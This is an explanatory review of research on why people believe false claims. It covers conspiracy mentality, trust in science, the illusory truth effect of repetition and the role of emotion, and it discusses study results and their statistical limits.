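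How much suspicion is reasonable also depends on where a person lives. Robson and colleagues cite research showing that belief in conspiracies is more common in more corrupt countries, where conspiracies are more plausible. The Turkish volunteers in Bruder's table may have given higher ratings partly because of their experience of politics, rather than because they think differently, though neither group of volunteers was representative of its country.

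Suspicious people don't seem to set a low bar for every kind of judgement. In Hungary, they were no more willing than others to believe true news. *Linking paranormal and conspiracy beliefs to illusory pattern perception* found that people with a stronger conspiracy mentality were slightly worse at detecting patterns in images, but not significantly more willing to report seeing one. The evidence best fits a low bar for claims that contradict an official account, such as the bicarbonate of soda claim, which contradicts mainstream medicine. But this is more a description than an explanation, because much of what the questionnaire measures is readiness to doubt official accounts.

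### Believing theories that cannot both be true

If people accept almost any alternative to the official account, they may accept two that contradict each other. Earlier studies found that people who agreed more that Princess Diana was murdered also agreed more that she faked her own death. But in *Just Dead, Not Alive*, van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues pointed out that this correlation can arise when most people reject both theories and differ only in how firmly they reject them.

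Miani and colleagues, in *Still Very Much Dead and Alive*, looked at individuals instead, reanalysing eight studies with 8,590 participants. They treated ratings of agreement as probabilities. Two theories that cannot both be true can have probabilities p and q that add up to at most 1, because both may be false. A person whose ratings add up to more is incoherent. Miani and Lewandowsky, in *Beliefs & Action Selection*, measure the degree of incoherence as the distance to the nearest pair of coherent answers. When p + q is greater than 1, that usually works out as

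incoherence = (p + q − 1) / √2

Someone who gives murder a probability of 0.8 and a faked death 0.7 scores 0.35, because the nearest coherent answers are 0.55 and 0.45.

StudyFinds' *Conspiracy Believers Are 91% Likely To Hold Incoherent Beliefs, Study Finds* (2026) reports that about 40% of participants high in conspiracy belief endorsed at least one incompatible theory. The statistical model predicted a 91% chance of incoherent beliefs for the most extreme believers and a 3% chance for people at the other end of the scale.

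Part of this contrast is arithmetic. A person who gives every conspiracy theory a probability below 0.5 cannot break the rule, while someone who rates everything highly is bound to. But StudyFinds reports that in a second experiment, with fictional events, inconsistency also appeared when the content had nothing to do with conspiracies. Agreement ratings also aren't quite probabilities. A respondent who agrees with both theories about Diana may only mean that either is more believable than a car accident. *Do you really believe that?* (Williams, Marques and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that some people who endorse conspiracy theories in surveys are insincere. Anyone who ticks "agree" throughout will seem to hold contradictory beliefs.

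### Which comes first?

Most of these studies measured suspicion and belief at the same time, so they can't show which came first. Accepting false claims could well make people more suspicious. Someone who comes to believe that a vaccine is deadly, for example, has to explain why doctors still recommend it, and a cover-up would explain that. Bertolotti and colleagues note that false information often serves as evidence for conspiracies and strengthens the convictions of existing believers. *Conspiracy Mentality Versus Belief in Conspiracy Theories* (2024) also acknowledges that general suspicion and belief in particular theories may each cause the other.

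False beliefs about COVID-19 and refusal of the vaccine could also have the same causes. In a survey of 2,065 Americans in July 2021, Enders and colleagues found that many of the same psychological, social and political characteristics predicted both. They argue it is plausible, though not proven, that some people refuse the vaccine first and adopt the false beliefs later to justify refusing.

The stability of conspiracy mentality suggests that a single false headline is unlikely to change it much, but two weeks is too short to rule out a gradual effect. Researchers could test for such an effect by measuring the same people's suspicions and beliefs repeatedly over several years. For a quicker test, they could show a random half of participants false claims that allege no plot, give everyone the five-item questionnaire, and then correct the claims.

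## Does trust in science protect people from false claims?

Surveys in several countries have found that people who trust scientists tend to believe fewer false claims about health, but these surveys don't prove that trust protects anyone. Trust helps much less when a false claim cites scientists, and experiments that briefly changed people's trust did not change what they intended to do about their health.

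### What does trust in science mean?

Trust in science is confidence that scientists and scientific institutions are competent and honest. Some surveys measure it with a single question about scientists. O'Brien, Palmer and Albarracin (2021), in *Misplaced trust*, used eight statements, such as that scientific theories are trustworthy. Wingen, Posten and Dohle (2025), in *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions*, distinguish trust in scientists from trust in scientific institutions and methods, and a person's lasting level of trust from changes that depend on the situation. The slogan "trust the science" means something different. *Using Normative Language When Describing Scientific Findings* objects that it implies a single science that always deserves trust.

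Trusting scientists is also different from knowing science. *Belief in science-related conspiracy theories is not just a matter of knowledge* (López-Navarro and Santos-Requejo, 2025) analysed a 2021 survey of 37,079 people in 38 countries, most of them in the European Union. The survey measured knowledge of science with nine factual questions and trust in scientists with separate questions. People who knew less about science were more likely to believe conspiracy theories about it, and so were people who mistrusted scientists.

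Knowledge of scientific methods is different from trust in science. O'Brien and colleagues tested this knowledge with questions such as which evidence best shows that a vibrating dumbbell builds strength. The right answer was a comparison with people who had used ordinary dumbbells, not a survey of how often owners of the vibrating dumbbell exercised.

### Trust and false health claims

*Susceptibility to misinformation about COVID-19 around the world* surveyed 5,000 people in Britain, Ireland, the United States, Spain and Mexico in April and May 2020. Participants rated their trust in scientists from 1 to 5 and the reliability of six false statements from 1 to 7. One statement was that gargling salt water or lemon juice reduces the risk of infection. The average rating was 2.46.

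People with more trust in scientists gave false claims lower ratings in all five countries. After controlling for age, education, politics, numeracy and trust in other institutions, each standard deviation of trust was associated with ratings 0.24 points lower overall, ranging from 0.16 in Mexico to 0.30 in the United States. The paper calls these coefficients standardised, but judging by the size of its intercepts, they appear to be in points on the seven-point scale. If so, 0.24 points is a little under a fifth of the standard deviation of belief. Numeracy had a stronger link, at 0.40 points.

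Trust in other institutions did not have the same benefit. Trust in government made almost no difference overall, and people who trusted journalists more rated the false statements slightly higher (0.11 points). In the Netherlands, however, *Trust in institutions and misinformation susceptibility both independently explain vaccine skepticism* reports that people with more trust in political institutions were somewhat better at telling true from false. The two results may be compatible. The Dutch analysis did not hold trust in scientists constant, so people who trust political institutions may have done better only because they also tend to trust scientists.

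The COVID-19 surveys scored only belief in false statements, so they can't show whether people who trusted science were good at telling true from false. Agley and Xiao (2021) included a true claim for comparison in *Misinformation about COVID-19*. They asked 660 people how believable they found five accounts of the pandemic, including the scientific consensus at the time that the virus came from animals. About 70% believed that account and largely rejected the others. According to a later paper by the team, *Intervening on Trust in Science to Reduce Belief in COVID-19 Misinformation*, the remaining participants did not disbelieve the scientific account, but they found the false or unlikely ones more believable than the majority did. Trust in science was strongly associated with which group a person belonged to.

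The best evidence on this point comes from Perlis, Santillana and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge and Misinformation Regarding Autism Risk Factors*. Between December 2025 and January 2026, they asked 30,288 American adults whether various factors increase the risk of autism. About 27% said that childhood vaccines do. The table compares people who trusted a group or person "a lot" with people who did not trust them at all. An odds ratio below 1 means those with a lot of trust were less likely to believe the claim, and one above 1 means they were more likely to.

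| Claimed cause of autism | Supported by evidence | Trust in scientists | Trust in hospitals and doctors | Trust in Donald Trump |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Childhood vaccines | No | 0.34 | 0.47 | 4.51 |
| Acetaminophen (Tylenol) in pregnancy | No | 0.49 | 0.64 | 4.50 |
| Genetic factors | Yes | 2.58 | 2.30 | 0.90 |

If half of the people with no trust in scientists believed the vaccine claim, an odds ratio of 0.34 would mean that about a quarter of otherwise similar people with a lot of trust believed it. For genetics, the same calculation gives a rise from 50% to 72%. People who trust scientists are therefore more likely to give the answer that the evidence supports, not just more likely to reject claims of every kind.

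The pattern extends to other health topics. Alabri cites a national survey in which Americans with less trust in institutions were more likely to believe false claims about statins, cancer and HPV. In another study, people who trusted medical science were less likely to "like" health misinformation on a simulated Twitter.

### Would more trust change anything?

All these results are correlations. Trust may lead people to reject false claims, but believing that vaccines cause autism could also reduce someone's trust in the scientists who deny it. Education, or some other factor, could affect both trust and belief.

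Wingen and colleagues tested whether trust in science affects health behaviour, where the correlation also looks strong. In the five-country COVID-19 surveys, each extra point of trust in scientists went with 73% higher odds of being willing to get vaccinated. In one experiment by Wingen and colleagues, 1,707 Germans who had not yet had a vaccine read ten real statements by scientists about the pandemic. Eight of the statements shown to one group had turned out correct, compared with only two of those shown to the other group, which came from the same scientists. In a pilot, this produced a difference in trust of 0.74 standard deviations.

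Participants who read the more accurate statements were no more willing to keep their distance or wash their hands, and were slightly less willing to wear masks or get vaccinated. Wingen and colleagues suspected that the scientists' mistakes had also frightened people, which could have hidden a benefit of trust, so they ran a further experiment. Across 3,761 participants, they found no meaningful effect of trust.

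These experiments are good evidence that a short-term boost in trust does little to improve health intentions. They are weaker evidence about trust built up over many years, which ten statements are unlikely to change much. They also didn't measure belief in false claims.

### False claims that cite scientists

O'Brien and colleagues suspected that trust in science could make people easier to fool when a false claim looks scientific. In their first two experiments, Americans read an invented story that a government laboratory had created the "Valza Virus" and covered it up. Half of them, chosen at random, read a version citing scientists at prominent universities, and the others read one citing activists. The third experiment used articles claiming that genetically modified food causes tumours. Participants then rated how credible the article was.

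The table shows estimated belief, from 1 to 5, for people one standard deviation above and below the average in trust.

| Article | High trust, cites scientists | High trust, cites activists | Low trust, cites scientists | Low trust, cites activists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virus, 532 people | 3.77 | 2.90 | 3.82 | 3.90 |
| Virus, 472 people | 3.48 | 2.83 | 3.55 | 3.32 |
| Modified food, 605 people | 3.59 | 2.98 | 3.96 | 3.77 |

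Scientific references made high-trust readers more likely to believe the article, by about half a standard deviation on average. They made almost no difference to low-trust readers, who found the article fairly believable with or without them. High-trust readers therefore lost most or all of their advantage when an article cited scientists, but they did not become more gullible than low-trust readers. The results for sharing were similar in two of the three experiments. O'Brien and colleagues, quoted by The Journalist's Resource, stress that their concern is people applying trust in science too broadly, not the trust itself.

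It's also debatable whether the high-trust readers made a mistake. Nobody could have known anything about an invented virus. A university laboratory is usually a better source on viruses than an activist, so a sensible reader would give the first version more weight. The low-trust readers ignored this difference and believed an activist's story about a secret laboratory.

In the experiments, participants answered the questions about trust after reading the article, which may have affected their answers. Someone convinced by the scientists in the article might have reported more trust in science as a result, which would produce part of the pattern.

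In both virus experiments, people who understood scientific methods believed the false articles less, whichever version they read. But in the experiment on modified food, one article described a real rat study that a journal had retracted. The scientific version of this article especially swayed readers who knew scientific methods well. It had the features they had learned to look for, such as experimental data and peer review, and it didn't mention the retraction.

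### Reminders to think critically and to trust

In a fourth experiment, O'Brien and colleagues tried to change how people read the article about modified food. Before reading it, one group gave three examples of people needing to think for themselves instead of blindly trusting what they are told. A second group gave three examples of science benefiting humanity, and a control group described three interesting landscapes.

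Among the 382 people who passed an attention check, average belief was 3.23 after the reminder to think critically, 3.40 after the reminder to trust science and 3.54 in the control group. Only the reminder to think critically clearly reduced belief compared with the control group. The difference between the two reminders was clear only when the analysis included people who had failed the attention check.

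A likely reason is that the critical reminder prompted people to evaluate the article they were reading. Remembering that science saves lives doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular article reports good science. But all the articles were false, so the experiment can't show that the critical reminder made people better at telling true from false. The reminder may have made them doubt everything, as its wording about blind trust seems likely to do.

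The trust reminder also did not make people noticeably more inclined to believe the version with scientific references. It should have if trust itself causes the vulnerability. But the reminder may have been too weak to raise trust, and O'Brien and colleagues did not report measuring trust in this experiment.

### Pseudoscience and accusations of censorship

Kuru and Zhang (2026), in *Alternative science against the corrupt elites?*, tested a more elaborate imitation of science on 900 adults in Singapore. Participants read a text that made false claims about COVID-19 vaccines or genetically modified food, or one about the rules of baseball. Some of the false texts used plain language, while others had a formal tone, invented statistics and a table of results. Half of the false texts also ended with a paragraph that used capital letters and exclamation marks to accuse the media and drug companies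 of censorship.

Pseudoscientific wording raised credibility by 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1 (d = 0.38), mainly for the vaccine claims. When the text also included a complaint about censorship, the gain shrank to 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. Kuru and Zhang had expected the accusation to make the claims more persuasive. They suggest that people may not have believed it, or that it reminded them of misinformation they had seen. The shouting style could also have put readers off.

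Singaporeans trust their institutions more than people in many countries do, so the accusation of censorship might work better elsewhere. Kuru and Zhang looked for signs of this among participants high in science-related populism, the belief that a self-serving elite controls science and suppresses dissent. These participants found the accusation no more credible than others did. They were less willing to get vaccinated after reading pseudoscience with the accusation, but more willing after reading pseudoscience without it. This odd pattern needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The study also measured populism, not trust in science, so it can't confirm that people who trust science are most impressed by scientific wording.

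### Trust, mistrust and credulity

Both too much and too little trust can lead to mistakes. *The role of epistemic trust and epistemic disruption in vaccine hesitancy* examines this with a questionnaire about how people treat what others tell them, on any subject. It distinguishes three attitudes, which the researchers call epistemic stances:

- **Trust** is openness to learning from others, especially from people who know the respondent well.
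- **Mistrust** is the expectation that relying on what people say will end in harm.
- **Credulity** is being easily persuaded, even against one's earlier beliefs.

A person can score high on more than one. The researchers surveyed 705 people in Britain in 2020 and 502 later in the pandemic, and showed them 20 non-political headlines. Mistrustful and credulous people both tended to have a stronger conspiracy mentality. The table gives other correlations, with the first survey before the slash and the second after it.

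| | Trust | Mistrust | Credulity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CRT score | −.06 | .00 | −.12 |
| Belief in specific COVID-19 conspiracy theories | −.06 | .19 | .17 |
| Belief in false headlines | .02 / −.02 | .06 / .14 | .13 / .17 |
| Belief in true headlines | .08 / .09 | .00 / .01 | −.05 / .03 |
| Telling true from false | .05 / .07 | −.06 / −.11 | −.15 / −.14 |

Mistrustful people believed true headlines as often as others did, and false ones as often or slightly more often. Credulous people believed more false headlines, but not more true ones. Neither attitude therefore seems to reflect a general tendency to accept or reject claims, which would affect belief in true and false headlines alike. Both go with somewhat poorer judgement, although the evidence for mistrust is weaker, and that link became uncertain once the researchers adjusted for the other attitudes and for demographics. Even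 the strongest correlation with headline scores, .17, explains only 3% of the variance.

Low CRT scores explain little of this. Mistrust was not linked to CRT scores, and credulity still predicted poorer judgement after adjusting for them. The researchers propose that unreliable or abusive treatment in childhood leads people to trust too little or too easily. But childhood trauma was not directly linked to headline scores, and the indirect links through mistrust and credulity were small.

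### Is distrust of science a form of conspiracy mentality?

Distrust of science overlaps with conspiracy mentality, partly because the two are measured with similar statements. The trust scale in *Misplaced trust* includes the statement that scientists intentionally keep their work secret, and Kuru and Zhang's populism scale includes one that scientists are "in cahoots with politics and business". People with a strong conspiracy mentality will tend to agree with both.

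Mistrust of expertise is still not the same thing as conspiracy mentality. In a survey of 832 Slovaks, Loziak and Havrillová (2024), in *Conspiracy Mentality*, measured mistrust of expertise with three items that don't mention a conspiracy, such as the statement that scientific facts don't help much with really important questions. Mistrust was one of several predictors of conspiracy mentality, along with resentment of elites and a feeling of unfair disadvantage. Robson and colleagues' study of verified and unverified conspiracies provides better evidence of the distinction. Trust in experts and conspiracy mentality each predicted how well people could tell verified conspiracies from unverified ones, with the other held constant, and did so about equally strongly.

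Politics is harder to separate from trust. Loziak and Havrillová found that mistrust of expertise also predicted voting for the far right. In the American autism survey, strong Republicans' odds of believing the vaccine claim were nearly four times those of strong Democrats, and trust in Trump was more strongly linked to that belief than distrust of scientists was. Perlis and colleagues' estimates for trust were adjusted for age, education, income and similar characteristics, but not for party, so some of the apparent benefit of trusting scientists may reflect party loyalty.

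Politics probably doesn't fully explain the link between trust in science and disbelief in false claims. In the five-country COVID-19 surveys, trust in scientists predicted disbelief even with political outlook held constant. Among the Americans, political outlook had no clear link with belief in the same analysis. One possible reason is that politics affects belief partly by changing whom people trust. In that case, both politics and trust would be causes.

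### Does the link hold for claims outside science?

If trust in science protects people from false claims because they accept what scientists tell them, it should help with claims about vaccines but not with a false story about a celebrity or a hotel chain. It should help with both if it is instead one sign of generally good judgement. Almost all of the evidence concerns health, so it can't show which explanation is right.

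The British headline surveys come closest to testing this with everyday news, but they measured trust in what other people say rather than trust in science, and it barely predicted whether participants could tell true headlines from false ones. Robson and colleagues' results suggest a wider benefit, since trust in experts predicted good judgement about alleged conspiracies in general. But experts include more than scientists, and rejecting an unverified conspiracy often means accepting an expert's account of what happened, which is much easier for people who already trust experts.

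## Why do repeated claims seem truer, and is anyone immune?

People tend to rate a claim as truer if they have seen or heard it before, even when they have no new reason to believe it. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. Party loyalty and distrust of scientists make some people more willing than others to believe particular claims, but repetition affects the average person in almost every group researchers have tested. Some individuals seem barely affected, but it is hard to tell who they are.

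### The first experiment and its successors

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, gave people 60 plausible but obscure statements on subjects such as politics, sports and the arts, and asked them to rate how certain they were that each one was true or false. One false statement, quoted in *That’s just like, your opinion, man*, was "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies". Participants did the task three times, two weeks apart. Some statements appeared in every session, and the others only once. Ratings of the repeated statements rose, whether true or false, while ratings of the others did not change.

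Most later experiments are shorter. Participants read some statements, do something else for a while, and then rate how true those statements and some new ones seem. The effect is the difference between the ratings of the repeated and new statements.

*The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) pooled 51 studies of how repetition makes statements seem truer. The effect averaged 0.53 standard deviations when researchers compared repeated statements with new ones, and 0.39 when they compared first and second ratings of the same statements, according to *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026). The 2026 review's own analysis covers 182 studies with 31,184 participants and puts the effect at 0.37, with a 95% interval of 0.30 to 0.44. Ye and colleagues adjusted this figure downwards because small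 studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the literature.

An effect of 0.37 means that the average rating of repeated statements is higher than about 64% of people's ratings of new ones. De keersmaecker, Dunning and colleagues report percentages in *Investigating the robustness of the illusory truth effect across individual differences*. In their five trivia experiments with yes-or-no answers, participants called 57% to 72% of repeated statements true, compared with 42% to 57% of new ones.

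Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects of repetition on true and false statements. Repetition therefore seems to make people more willing to accept the repeated claims without helping them tell true from false. Sultan and colleagues' results for familiar headlines also suggest this.

### Three explanations

**Ease of processing**, or fluency, is the most widely accepted explanation. Reading a statement once makes it easier to take in the second time. The reader notices this ease and, without realising that it comes from the earlier reading, treats it as a sign that the statement is true.

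If this is right, anything else that makes a statement easier to process should also make it seem truer. *Assessing the truth effect's reliability and test–retest stability* (Calio, Nadarevic and Musch, 2025) describes an experiment in which people were more likely to judge statements true when better colour contrast made the text easier to read. De keersmaecker and colleagues cite a similar result for rhyme. People should also be able to learn to associate ease with falsehood, and Ye and colleagues cite research in which the effect reversed after participants had done so.

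**Recollection** is a more deliberate process. A reader remembers having seen the claim and takes that as evidence that it is true, perhaps assuming that it came from a reliable source. Unkelbach and Stahl (2009), in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, treat recollection and ease of processing as separate causes of the effect. De keersmaecker and colleagues cite experiments in which the effect still appeared for statements that people didn't remember seeing, which suggests that recollection isn't the only cause. Recollection could also make a claim seem less true, if the reader remembers that its source was unreliable.

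**Links in memory** explain the effect in a newer account, the referential theory of Unkelbach and Rom. Someone may know of Van Gogh and *Starry Night* without connecting either to the town of Saint-Rémy. Reading that Van Gogh painted *Starry Night* in Saint-Rémy links all three in memory, so they fit together at the next encounter, and the reader takes this coherence as a sign of truth. The theory predicts that a paraphrase should work about as well as an exact repetition, but that a sentence combining the same names in a contradictory way should not. It also predicts a larger effect when people process the statement more deeply the first time.

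Paraphrasing a claim also makes it seem truer. Ye and colleagues found an average effect of 0.63 for paraphrases and 0.36 for exact repetitions, though the paraphrase figure comes from only 16 results and the difference is not significant. Unkelbach and Rom also found a larger effect after deeper processing. But fluency theory can explain the paraphrase effect too, because an idea can become easier to grasp even when the wording changes. The two theories are compatible, and Ye and colleagues warn against using their analysis to choose between them.

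### Does one exposure make fake news believable?

Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018) tested political headlines instead of trivia, and De keersmaecker and colleagues reanalysed their data. Participants first saw four true and four false headlines and said whether they had seen them before. After some unrelated questions, they rated the accuracy of the same eight headlines and eight new ones on a four-point scale. The 723 people in the reanalysis rated repeated headlines 2.01 on average and new ones 1.92, an effect of 0.17 standard deviations. The effect was not significantly smaller for headlines that conflicted with a participant's politics.

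A single exposure therefore makes a headline more believable, but only by about a tenth of a point. Ye and colleagues also found an average effect of 0.17 across headline experiments, less than half the figure for trivia and similar statements. They suggest that researchers often choose trivia for its ambiguity but don't choose headlines that way, and that a social media format may make readers more wary. They also cite evidence that repetition can make people more willing to share false headlines.

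Each further repetition raises belief, but tends to add less than the one before. Ye and colleagues left out experiments in which people saw a statement several times before the test, so their averages measure the effect of one earlier exposure.

Repetition does not reliably increase measured belief in extremely implausible statements, but it may still make them seem slightly more plausible. If one repetition made every claim seem 0.2 standard deviations more plausible, acceptance would rise by 8 percentage points for a claim that 50% of readers accept, but by only about 1 point for a claim that 2% accept. Most experiments would miss an increase that small.

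### Can people use what they already know?

Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, found that people often fail to use what they know when they judge repeated statements. Someone who knows that the Pacific is the largest ocean may still find it more believable that the Atlantic is the largest after hearing that claim repeatedly. Fazio and colleagues proposed that people first judge a statement by how easy it is to process and search their memory for facts only if that doesn't settle the matter, rather than searching for facts first and relying on ease only when they find none.

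The order makes a large difference. Suppose that 80% of the time, a reader can retrieve the fact that refutes a false statement. With nothing else to go on, the reader guesses "true" half the time. Repetition makes the reader rely on ease for 20% of the statements that reach that step, and the reader always answers "true" to those.

| | Accepts a new false statement | Accepts a repeated false statement |
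| --- | --- | --- |
| Ease first | 10% | 28% |
| Facts first | 10% | 12% |

*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) compared the two models. Both fitted the older data about equally well, but two new experiments with 324 participants, designed to distinguish them, clearly favoured the model in which people consult what they know first. If that result holds up, knowledge protects people quite well as long as they can retrieve it, and repetition is mainly a danger for claims they can't check from memory, which include much of the news.

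### Delay, warnings and labels

The table shows how the average effect varies with experimental conditions in Ye and colleagues' analysis. These averages come from different studies, so other differences between the studies may explain some of the variation.

| Condition | Average effect (95% interval) |
| --- | --- |
| Read or heard the statement passively the first time | 0.47 (0.34 to 0.60) |
| Did an unrelated task with it, such as rating interest | 0.42 (0.34 to 0.50) |
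| Judged its truth the first time | 0.10 (−0.03 to 0.23) |
| No sign of whether it was true | 0.43 (0.36 to 0.50) |
| Sign that it was false | −0.18 (−0.33 to −0.03) |
| No warning before the first exposure | 0.44 (0.32 to 0.57) |
| Warning that some statements were false | 0.34 (0.25 to 0.43) |
| Test immediately afterwards | 0.46 (0.35 to 0.56) |
| Test more than a week later | 0.25 (0.06 to 0.44) |

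Repetition has almost no effect when people judge a statement's truth the first time they encounter it, probably because judging prompts them to recall relevant knowledge. This protection seems to fade after about two days. Telling people that a particular statement is false works even better, and on average repetition then makes the statement seem less true. The method matters, though, because feedback and information about unreliable sources reduced the effect, while labels on the statements made no reliable difference. The evidence on labels comes from only five results, and Ye and colleagues cite one study in which the label "disputed" had little impact but "false" eliminated the effect.

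General warnings are less useful. The difference in the table is not significant after adjusting for other features of the studies. But 44% of the results lacked clear information about warnings, and the analysis excluded experiments designed to test ways of reducing the effect. Ye and colleagues cite one experiment in which a warning before the first exposure helped.

The effect of delay is clearer when a single study varies it. In an experiment in Henderson's doctoral thesis, the effect of repetition was measured immediately and after a day, a week and a month, and it shrank over time.

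### Do intelligence, thinking style or age reduce the effect?

Some traits might make people more susceptible to repetition, and others less. Intelligent people remember more, so an earlier encounter with a claim might influence them more. Analytic people might question the feeling that a claim is true. People with a high need for closure might rely on familiarity to settle the question quickly.

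De keersmaecker and colleagues looked for these patterns in seven studies with 2,196 participants. Every study found an illusory truth effect, but its size was not clearly related to any of the traits. The data were 21 times more likely if cognitive ability made no difference to the size of the effect than if it did. The same ratio was about 8 for scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) and about 11 for need for closure, which only one study measured.

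High CRT scorers are better at telling true headlines from false ones, but there is no good evidence that they are less swayed by repetition. Giving people more time to think doesn't seem to help either. In three experiments for *Judging fast and slow* (Nadarevic, Schnuerch and Stegemann, 2021), time pressure did not increase the effect of repetition, although the researchers had expected hurried people to rely more on how easily a claim is processed.

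Other studies have found links with personality, but few of the links have held up. Calio and colleagues describe a study in which people with a high need for closure showed a larger effect, but only when the test came a few minutes after the first exposure. In *The Truth Effect Depends on Need for Cognition*, Zajdler, Rouder and Schnuerch sorted the participants in two datasets into those who showed the effect and those who did not. People who enjoyed effortful thinking were more likely to show it, perhaps because they process statements more deeply the first time.

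Findings on age also conflict. Dechêne and colleagues' analysis found no difference between young and old. Calio and colleagues describe an experiment in which the effect was larger in older people than in younger people when tested immediately, but slightly smaller after a month. In another experiment, knowledge tended to protect older adults but not younger ones. Brashier (2018) suggests that older people's greater knowledge may protect them. That could help with trivia and long-established facts but not with a new political rumour, and Lyons's study of news headlines found that earlier exposure affected older Americans more.

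### Is anyone immune?

These comparisons require a reliable measure of the effect in each person. Calio and colleagues measured it twice in 166 people, about a week apart and with different statements. In both sessions, nearly two-thirds of participants rated repeated statements higher than new ones. But the size of a person's effect in the first session was almost unrelated to its size in the second (r = .04). A second experiment with 116 students gave a correlation of .12.

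Measurement this noisy can hide real links with other traits. If the trait itself is measured perfectly, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

With a reliability of .10, a true correlation of .50 would appear as only .16, which a typical study of 200 people would often miss. De keersmaecker and colleagues' three studies of CRT scores had 1,258 participants in total, enough to detect an observed correlation of about .08, which would correspond to a true correlation of .25. Their results therefore make a strong link with the CRT unlikely but do not rule out a modest one. *A Psychometrics of Individual Differences in the Truth Effect* likewise attributes much of the inconsistency in this research to unreliable measurement.

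Measuring each person more times seems to reveal stable differences in how much repetition affects them. De Keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues (2025), in *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time*, collected 108,600 judgements from 543 people in Belgium and Britain, an average of 200 each, over five sessions in 33 days. Repetition consistently affected some people more than others. The effect was small or almost absent in many people and large in relatively few. These differences were modestly related to a preference for things that are easy to process.

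This is the best evidence that some people are nearly immune, at least under these experimental conditions. Calio and colleagues see no obvious explanation for why their own results differ, though the longer study used more judgements, a more advanced statistical model and a much shorter gap between exposure and test. The longer study found nobody for whom repetition consistently made claims less believable, whereas an earlier reanalysis of eight datasets concluded that a few such people exist.

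People are poor judges of how much repetition affects them. *People underestimate the influence of repetition on truth judgments* describes an experiment in which participants predicted how much repetition would affect them and other people. They underestimated the effect, especially on themselves, and their predictions were not significantly related to how strongly it affected them two days later.

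### How a shared bias can still produce differences

Even if repetition affected everyone equally, people would end up with different beliefs because they encounter different claims. Experiments don't show this because they give all participants the same amount of repetition.

Suppose two people are equally good at telling true headlines from false ones, each with a truth sensitivity (d′) of 1 and a neutral threshold. Both accept 69% of true headlines and 31% of false ones. Suppose also that repetition makes a headline 0.2 standard deviations more plausible, slightly less than in the weakest of the yes-or-no trivia experiments. If one person has seen all the true headlines in a test before and none of the false ones, they will accept 76% of the true ones and 31% of the false ones, for a d′ of 1.2. If the other has seen only the false ones, they will accept 69% of the true ones and 38% of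 the false ones, for a d′ of 0.8.

The 0.4 gap is about as large as the one between Democrats and Republicans in Sultan and colleagues' pooled experiments. Real differences in exposure are less extreme than in this example, and a single exposure to a headline probably has a smaller effect. But the example shows how a headline test can make people with different news sources seem to differ in ability.

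Exposure varies a lot. Lyons, King and colleagues tracked the browsing of a group of Americans and found that most of them visited no low-credibility health sites. De keersmaecker and colleagues had to exclude 217 of the 992 participants in the headline experiment because those participants already knew some of the material. It is harder to show how much of the difference in belief comes from exposure, because people who already believe a claim may choose sources that repeat it.

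### When is it reasonable to trust a familiar claim?

Familiarity can be good evidence. De keersmaecker and colleagues endorse the view of Reber and Unkelbach that ease of processing is a justified cue to truth in most situations. Bayes' rule shows when this is so. The odds that a familiar claim is true are

odds before × (share of true claims heard before ÷ share of false claims heard before)

Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and someone has already heard 60% of the true claims on the subject but only 20% of the false ones. The odds that a familiar claim is true are then 3 to 1, or 75%. True claims are often more familiar than false ones because errors vary. A battle has only one correct date, so people who look it up will repeat the same one, while those who get it wrong will spread their errors over many.

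In the standard experiment, researchers repeat true and false statements equally often, so familiarity is not evidence of truth. The likelihood ratio is 1, and the odds that a statement is true should not change. Participants often know that the list contains falsehoods. Their mistake is that they fail to discount familiarity that comes from the experiment itself, not that they generally trust familiar claims.

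The same thing can happen outside the laboratory. If ten friends copy a rumour from one post, a reader meets it ten times but has only one source for it. Advertisers and propagandists can also repeat a claim because familiarity makes it more persuasive. Where false claims spread further than true ones, familiarity should make people more suspicious. If a reader has heard 40% of the false claims on a subject but only 20% of the true ones, and would otherwise give a claim even odds of being true, a familiar claim has a 33% chance of being true. The experiments in which people came to associate ease with falsehood suggest that they can adjust to such an environment, but they would have to find out which familiar claims were false.

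## Do strong emotions make people believe or share false claims?

Strong emotions, especially anger, seem to make people more willing to share claims, whether true or false. The evidence that emotions make people believe false claims is weaker, partly because believing a claim, or recognizing that it is false, can itself provoke an emotion.

### Mood, reaction and reliance on feeling

Researchers use the word "emotion" for three things. A mood is what someone already feels before seeing a claim, such as irritation after a bad day at work. A reaction is the feeling the claim provokes. Reliance on feeling is the habit of treating feelings as a guide to what is true. How strongly someone feels doesn't determine whether they rely on feeling, so an angry person may still check the facts.

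Emotions also differ in arousal (how intense they are) and valence (how pleasant they are). Anger and excitement are both intense, but only excitement is pleasant. If intense feelings interfere with careful thought, angry people and excited people should both believe more falsehoods. If pleasant moods make people trusting and unpleasant ones make them wary, as some older research on gullibility suggests, happy people should believe more falsehoods and sad people fewer.

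### Do people in an emotional mood believe more falsehoods?

Martel, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news*, asked 409 Americans how strongly they currently felt each of 20 emotions, then showed them ten true and ten false political headlines. People who reported stronger emotions rated the false headlines as more accurate, but not the true ones. This was the case for both pleasant and unpleasant emotions, which counts against the idea that bad moods make people wary. On a four-point scale, the estimated accuracy rating of false headlines rose from 1.50 among people with the least negative emotion to 2.45 among those with the most, though most people were far from these extremes.

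As with the Cognitive Reflection Test, careless answering could produce the link, because people who tick boxes at random will overrate false headlines and also report more shame, fear and hostility than most people feel during a survey. Martel and colleagues argue against this explanation because people who reported feeling interested, alert or attentive were no worse at telling true headlines from false ones. But careful participants probably report a lot of those three feelings anyway, so random answers would not raise their scores. The lack of a link for these feelings therefore fits carelessness about as well as it fits a real effect of emotion.

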